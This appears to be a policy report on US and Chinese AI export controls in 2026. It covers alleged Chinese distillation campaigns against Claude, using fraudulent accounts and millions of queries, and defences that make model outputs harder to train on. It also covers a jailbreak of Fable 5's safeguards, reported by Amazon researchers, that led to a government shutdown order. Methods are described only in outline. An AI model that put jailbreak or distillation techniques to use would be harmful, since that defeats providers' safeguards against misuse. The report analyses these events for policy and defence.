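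For general models, the gains vary a lot with the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. They compared it with the original model and with a version trained only on questions and final answers. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains much harder competition problems.

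| What the student trained on | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on worked solutions greatly improved the student model's arithmetic, but on harder problems it raised scores only one to five percentage points more than training on plain answers did. Even the arithmetic gain probably overstates the student's new ability. The student started below 1 per cent on school problems and may mostly have needed to learn to work step by step before answering.

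These figures are hard to apply to the companies that American developers have accused. Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many parameters as this student. A model that size has the capacity to learn far more from a teacher, but it also has much less left to learn.

### The accusations

Suspicion of Chinese developers dates back to at least 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Google later reported similar attempts against Gemini.

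The first detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
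| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the traffic, MiniMax clearly saw value in training on the newest model's outputs.

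Anthropic was highly confident in all three attributions, which it based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. But it published its totals and conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and used the same statement to argue that their rapid progress was not evidence against the chip export controls it supports.

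On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that he was concerned that the copies could seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could strip out the safeguards. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

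Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to a news report carried by Euronext (2026), it alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day. The operators mainly wanted Claude's software engineering and agentic skills, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

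A control on weights would not have applied to any of this. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

### Kimi K3 and the replies

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the US government soon accused it of distillation. According to the Atlantic Council, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. On 22 July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), and researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time between the two releases. Fable 5 had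 also been unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks in June.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to technical innovations in K3 that Moonshot could not have got from Claude's answers. This is a good reason to doubt that distillation explains the whole model, but it does not rule out that Moonshot also used some of Claude's answers.

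Moonshot had not commented by 23 July. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026).

In September, Anthropic widened its accusations, saying it had disrupted distillation by seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a news report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving the company's most powerful class of models, which includes Fable 5.

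The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. These conclusions go well beyond Anthropic's claim in February that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

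### How much are 29 million exchanges worth?

If each of the 29 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, they would total 29 billion tokens. If Alibaba were training a model on 20 trillion tokens, Claude's answers would make up about 0.15 per cent of them.

Both inputs are guesses. The three agencies wrote of "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges", which is consistent with an average of around 1,000 tokens per exchange, but sessions with a programming agent can be much longer. If the average were 10,000 tokens, the share would be about 1.5 per cent.

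Even 0.15 per cent could matter, because most of the trillions of tokens go into a first stage of training, in which the model learns language and general knowledge from web pages, books and computer code. A later stage uses far fewer examples to teach the model how to apply what it knows. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train the small Qwen and Llama models. The Alibaba campaign would have produced 36 times as many.

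The content matters too, because public code mostly shows finished programs, while an agent's session also shows how the agent tested the program, found a fault and fixed it. Without these sessions, Alibaba would have had to pay skilled programmers to write such examples or generate them with its own models.

A teacher model can also help by grading the student's answers instead of writing examples for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose. A grade may be a single token but can guide training on an answer of several thousand tokens, so a token count greatly understates its value.

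But the number of exchanges doesn't show that Alibaba gained much. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the exchanges it used for training, how many were repetitive or wrong, or what its model would have learned without them. The only direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results.

A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE thinks distillation is becoming less important as Chinese models approach American ones and training shifts towards reinforcement learning. He argued that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its output. This argument is strong because K3's weights are public, so a rival could train on its full output probabilities as well as its answers. But it applies mainly to imitation, and is weaker when a rival uses a hosted model to set tasks and grade attempts.

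### Making answers harder to learn from

A provider can look for distillation in the pattern of requests and close the accounts involved. It can also make the answers less useful for training, most simply by hiding the model's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, and generally even less from answers alone. But they still learned something from the summaries, and when the reasoning is hidden, customers who want to check an answer see less of the explanation.

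Another approach is to rewrite the teacher model's reasoning before showing it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that lets the teacher reason properly first, then alters the text so that students learn less from it. Two students that were already fairly capable, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did worse after training on the altered text. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start barely worked, since students stayed within 3 per cent of their results with unaltered text.

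*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) presents a method that changes the style of a teacher model's answers by adjusting the model's internal calculations as it writes. The method consistently reduced what student models learned, while adding little delay and leaving most answers correct. But it acts only on malicious requests, which the provider must first recognise, and a request made for distillation can look just like a customer's ordinary question.

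These defences are new, and their reported strength depends on what their inventors assume about the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that whether a defence is judged to work can depend on how many requests the attacker can make and how many different prompts it has. A defence that stops an attacker from training a model on a few thousand examples might fail against a company with millions. The defences also lack mathematical guarantees. *DistillGuard* notes that the standard technique for limiting what an output reveals would add so much random noise that the text would be unusable.

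The best evidence from outside the laboratory appeared in late November. Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, Z.AI had been relying to some extent on American models, and their providers had found a way to make this harder. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. That same week, Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

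### How far an open API weakens a control on weights

Most foreign users could not use 29 billion tokens of Claude's answers, because they have no large model to train. The companies that could use them already have good models, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. A US government that restricted weights would especially want to keep the weights from these companies, but an open API gives the companies a way to recover part of what the restriction denies them. If they publish the resulting model, as Moonshot published K3, everyone else can download it, and a US control on closed American weights would not prevent this.

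Companies that distil a model through remote access still get much less than the weights would give them. Somebody who obtained the weights of Fable 5 could run it at full strength as soon as they had the hardware. A company that distils it has to pay for a training run and ends up with a model that is stronger in some areas than in others. The posting of RC4 in 1994 gave foreign programmers the exact cipher permanently, but a distilled model falls behind whenever the original improves, and the company then has to go back to the provider for new answers.

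Limits on computing power can reinforce a control on weights, because distillation on this scale also takes a lot of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made this connection in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which urges the White House to follow up its own April memorandum with measures on access to advanced chips.

If the API stays open, a control on weights can delay the most capable foreign developers but probably cannot keep an ability from them for good. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the provider detects distillation and how little a rival can learn from the model's answers. The Business Times's account of GLM-5.5 suggests that good defences can lengthen the delay, although the same anonymous source said that the new limits on computing power could push the model's launch into 2027.

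## What happened when the United States restricted access itself in June 2026?

Until June 2026, the US government largely let American developers decide which foreigners could use their hosted models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department took that decision away from Anthropic for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By late that evening, nobody could use either model, even in the United States. The department dropped the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

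### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general customers and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair software weaknesses.

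Officials were already uneasy about who was getting an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. According to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

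Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

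At 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

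He had used an is-informed letter, so the requirement took effect at once. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access around 10 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

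### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

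Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company said it had seen the bypass reveal a few minor, known software weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. The company disclosed this on 30 June. It said that every other model it tested could write an equivalent demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

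Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen.

Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, because it named the other models it had tested and the administration offered no comparable evidence. The government may have worried about what else the bypass could unlock. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5, and officials had roughly a day to judge whether one weakness in those safeguards implied others. FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but Anthropic had presumably strengthened the safeguards by then.

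The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no sign before the ultimatum that the government saw a national security threat.

Some observers suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. In Anthropic's lawsuit over those measures, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the record the government submitted to justify them as "slim" (*Order on Cross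 Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order.

None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to, so Anthropic was not the only company that concerned officials. But only Anthropic received an order backed by penalties.

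### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. The government then backed down in two steps.

| Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
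|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The list attached to the second letter contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

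The list largely removed the problem that had forced the shutdown. The exemption covered an approved organisation's foreign employees as well as its American ones, so Anthropic had to identify the organisation but did not have to check each user's nationality. A list like this works for a hundred institutions but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The second letter also meant that, for four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for the one with more.

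On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a copy seen by Reuters, lists three commitments Anthropic had made in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

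Anthropic published more detail about its part of the agreement. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to some future models, so officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and supply computing power for joint research.

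None of the published terms required Anthropic to deny foreigners access. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users worldwide. Anthropic announced the same day that access to Mythos 5 had also been restored, although the day before it had said it was still working with the government to extend that model to more domestic and foreign partners. Commerce had written its order as a rule about foreigners, but it accepted better safeguards and more visibility into what Anthropic was building instead.

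### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that the exported items will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

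BIS had never sent an is-informed letter this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown found the letter new in several ways. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export. Its three opinions on cloud computing had suggested the opposite about access. The letter also used a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

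The military-intelligence provision fits the dispute over Mythos's partners better than the jailbreak. If officials feared that a partner might pass its access on to China, they were worried about diversion in the ordinary sense of export law, and Lutnick referred in the second letter to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks". But that fear would have justified restricting certain partners or countries, and does not explain why a Canadian accountant could not use Fable 5.

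On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they questioned whether the department had followed the public-notice and interagency steps that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what the factual basis was for finding a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard.

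Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the closest reading of the regulations. For foreigners inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code.

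Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract some of the model's abilities through its answers. The essay responds by comparing this to working back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to source code. A skilled person can do this with effort, yet the EAR do not treat the release of object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good answer for a Chinese student in Boston but less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. The best argument for users abroad is the one BIS accepted in 2014, that the program never leaves the server.

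The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the EAR's exemption for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

Lawyers could still make a case for the government. Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That supports treating the model as a controlled item, but Commerce also had to show that a user in Toronto had received it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a possible free speech problem, since courts have treated published code as protected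 speech.

### Weights, answers or any use

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his analysis three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. He set out three ways to understand what Commerce was restricting.

If the order covered the weights, it had a sound basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But it would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, and both models could have kept running for customers. Rozenshtein thought that even this narrower order might backfire by shutting out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick did not invoke ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control on closed weights.

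Alternatively, Commerce may have meant to restrict dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, which Rozenshtein thought might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then be a precaution that made sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick neither mentioned answers nor named the controlled items they might help develop. It adds that an answer nobody has yet requested is at most potential access.

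The last reading is that any use of the model by a foreigner counted as an export. Anthropic acted on this reading, which has the weakest legal basis of the three. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Commerce Department power over remote use, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

The second letter is fairly strong evidence that Commerce meant the restriction to cover any use of the model. In it, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of more than 100 outside organisations, and Anthropic responded by restoring those organisations' access to its service. People who use a hosted model would not have needed an exemption from a rule about weights, and if the rule had been about dangerous answers, Lutnick would presumably have mentioned them in the exemption.

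### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

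Legion told the court that Fable 5 was integral to building and operating its platform. The company might have found it hard to prove much harm, since the model had been available for less than four days before the shutdown. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Because the case was dismissed, no court decided whether using a hosted model can be an export. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the same lawyers point out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing the restriction and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The lawyers were not neutral, but their complaint matches the letter's known terms. A company in Anthropic's position would face the same legal uncertainty next time and would again have reason not to test the law while it faced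 criminal penalties.

### Reactions abroad

Politicians in several allied countries took the shutdown as proof that they depended too much on the United States. Public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to advanced models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, describes the order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs and calls for greater European digital autonomy. Some customers and governments also took more interest in models that the US government could not withdraw.

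The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed. It also reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter within a week, asking the US government to lift the restrictions. They objected partly because the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair software.

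Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, suggests that the United States adopt clear rules about when it would cut off its allies, and eventually put those rules into law. The United States cannot promise never to cut them off, and they would still be dependent, but they could at least plan for an interruption.

### The case for emergency orders

An AI company can release a dangerous model to millions of people in a day, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the order, but in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* they accept that a model like Mythos could help an attacker against fragile financial systems or infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Just Security adds that Commerce may have only private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Forecast International's *Echoes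 of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that Amodei himself had argued, days before the order, that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

Amodei had attached conditions, including an outside assessment and protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The Amazon report might count as an outside assessment, but the letter gave no reasons and so offered none of that protection. The letter also contradicted the government's stated policy. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

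Graylin and Rosenwasser object most strongly to the damage to American laboratories. They say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents by now, whom the order did not affect, so the figure overstates how many engineers the order locked out. Their argument about trust is stronger, because a business that loses a service overnight without learning why has good reason to doubt that the next interruption will be short.

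Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that no developer can make a useful model impossible to misuse. If one narrow bypass is enough to justify a shutdown, the government could shut down almost any advanced model whenever it liked. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not defy the White House. OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 after only a request, which suggests that this person was right.

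### Fast, but badly aimed

In 2026, one letter from the government to one company stopped two models worldwide in an evening. In the 1990s, the government had no comparable power over encryption that had already shipped. It could not stop foreign copies of PGP from working, and the closest it could come was having VeriSign revoke a bank's special certificate.

The restriction could take effect that quickly only because Anthropic held the only working copies, or at least controlled every service that ran them. Commerce could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, that model could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so an attacker who wanted only those results lost very little on 12 June.

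The order also mainly affected people the government had no reason to fear. The provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Anthropic already refused to serve China. The complete shutdown stopped Chinese users who had got round that ban, but it also cut off everyone else, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Two weeks later, Commerce made the control more precise by naming the organisations that could use Mythos 5 instead of the people who could not. Fable 5's public customers did not regain access until Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether.

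## Which rules reach computing power or services instead of copies?

The June 2026 order restricted a hosted model under a statute written for transfers of goods, software and technology. Congress was already considering a bill to extend that statute to remote use, and in November Commerce found a way to restrict rented computing power without waiting for the bill. By contrast, China proposed to restrict copies of its most advanced models but explicitly said that foreigners could keep using them as a service.

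### A bill about remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, license it and penalise violations (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate's banking committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*).

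The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House passed defines remote access as a foreign person reaching an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds "remote access" alongside exports and re-exports throughout the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS would have much the same powers over remote access as over exports.

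Supporters mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to access AI chips they are not allowed to buy. This overstates the bill, which would let BIS require licences for remote access but would not itself impose that requirement.

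The bill also extends beyond hardware. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the bill's subject as remote access to American "goods, software, or technology", and a hosted model's weights are software or technology. If the bill covers rented chips, which is its main purpose, it probably covers hosted models too, because in both cases customers send instructions over a network and get results back. An AI company could object that its customers reach only its service and never the weights, but customers who rent chips have no physical access to them either.

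With such a law in force, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have had a much sounder basis. The bill requires the Secretary to find a serious risk, but not to publish the finding. He must also keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their likely economic effects, but the committees cannot veto them. A letter to a single company might not count as a regulation.

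A broad rule under the bill could also bring back the problem that made Anthropic shut its models down. The definition of remote access would cover foreign persons inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle who used a model hosted in Oregon. It includes negligent access, and other clauses apply to people who provide access as well as those who use it. A provider that was careless about its customers' nationality could therefore face civil penalties. In criminal cases, prosecutors would have to prove the same state of mind as they do now.

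### Licences for chips that someone else will rent

American exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company, wherever the company wanted them delivered. But the company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia, because a Malaysian firm owned them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS.

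An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will give certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case.

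BIS controls the shipment of the chip, and whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the data centre will do with it. BIS therefore did not have to claim that renting out a chip is an export. The licence requirement for private government networks in the 2000 encryption rules worked in much the same way.

The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. A data centre needs a licence when it later takes on a large Chinese customer. One that already had such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Otherwise it faces restrictions on future exports. BIS cannot switch off a chip in Malaysia, just as it could not recall a copy of PGP, but data centres that want the next generation of chips have good reason to comply.

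How many customers the rule affects depends on what counts as "significant". BIS describes its target as computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. Training a model with 10^26 operations would occupy ten thousand chips for months, whereas Kimi K3 can run on a single machine with eight chips. A limit based on what training requires would still let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power to run finished models.

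BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption could be hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and a cloud provider may be unable to see which its customer is doing, as one provider told BIS before the 2009 opinion.

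The rule clearly covers a Chinese company that rents enough chips in Malaysia to train its own model. It usually does not affect a company that sends questions to an American model instead. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. For the same reason, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict such rentals.

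It is less clear whether the new licence applies when an American developer serves its model from a data centre abroad, though the more natural reading is that it does not cover API customers. A Chinese-owned firm that sent a huge number of requests to the data centre would, in a sense, have indirect access to a lot of computing power. But it could not use the chips to train its own model, and BIS presents the licence mainly as a way to hinder such training.

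BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, a check that Anthropic had trouble with when it tried to exclude Chinese-owned firms.

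### What remains of the control on weights

Now that BIS has rescinded the 2025 weight control, no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers the weights of advanced models. Closed weights are still subject to the general provisions of the EAR. An American company would need a licence to send them to Iran, to most companies on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties, or to anyone it knew would use them to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS could also send another is-informed letter.

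A developer can probably send closed weights to most other recipients abroad without applying for a licence. The United States therefore ended 2026 with a new licence requirement for chips that Chinese companies might rent, but no requirement designed for the models that run on those chips.

### China's draft list

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers.

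An annex sets the thresholds. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the main ones, and Rong's (荣, 2026) Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* gives further details. "Restricted" means an exporter needs a licence.

| Technology | Threshold | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: 10^26 training operations; 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export | Restricted |
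| Models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service | None | Restricted |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | None | Prohibited |
| Agents that plan | Tasks of 20 or more steps, broken down with 80% accuracy, and 90% success on each part | Restricted |
| Agents that work together | 60 or more at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency | Restricted |
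| Agents that use tools | 200 or more outside tools, 90% accuracy in choosing them, and 90% success when combining three or more | Restricted |
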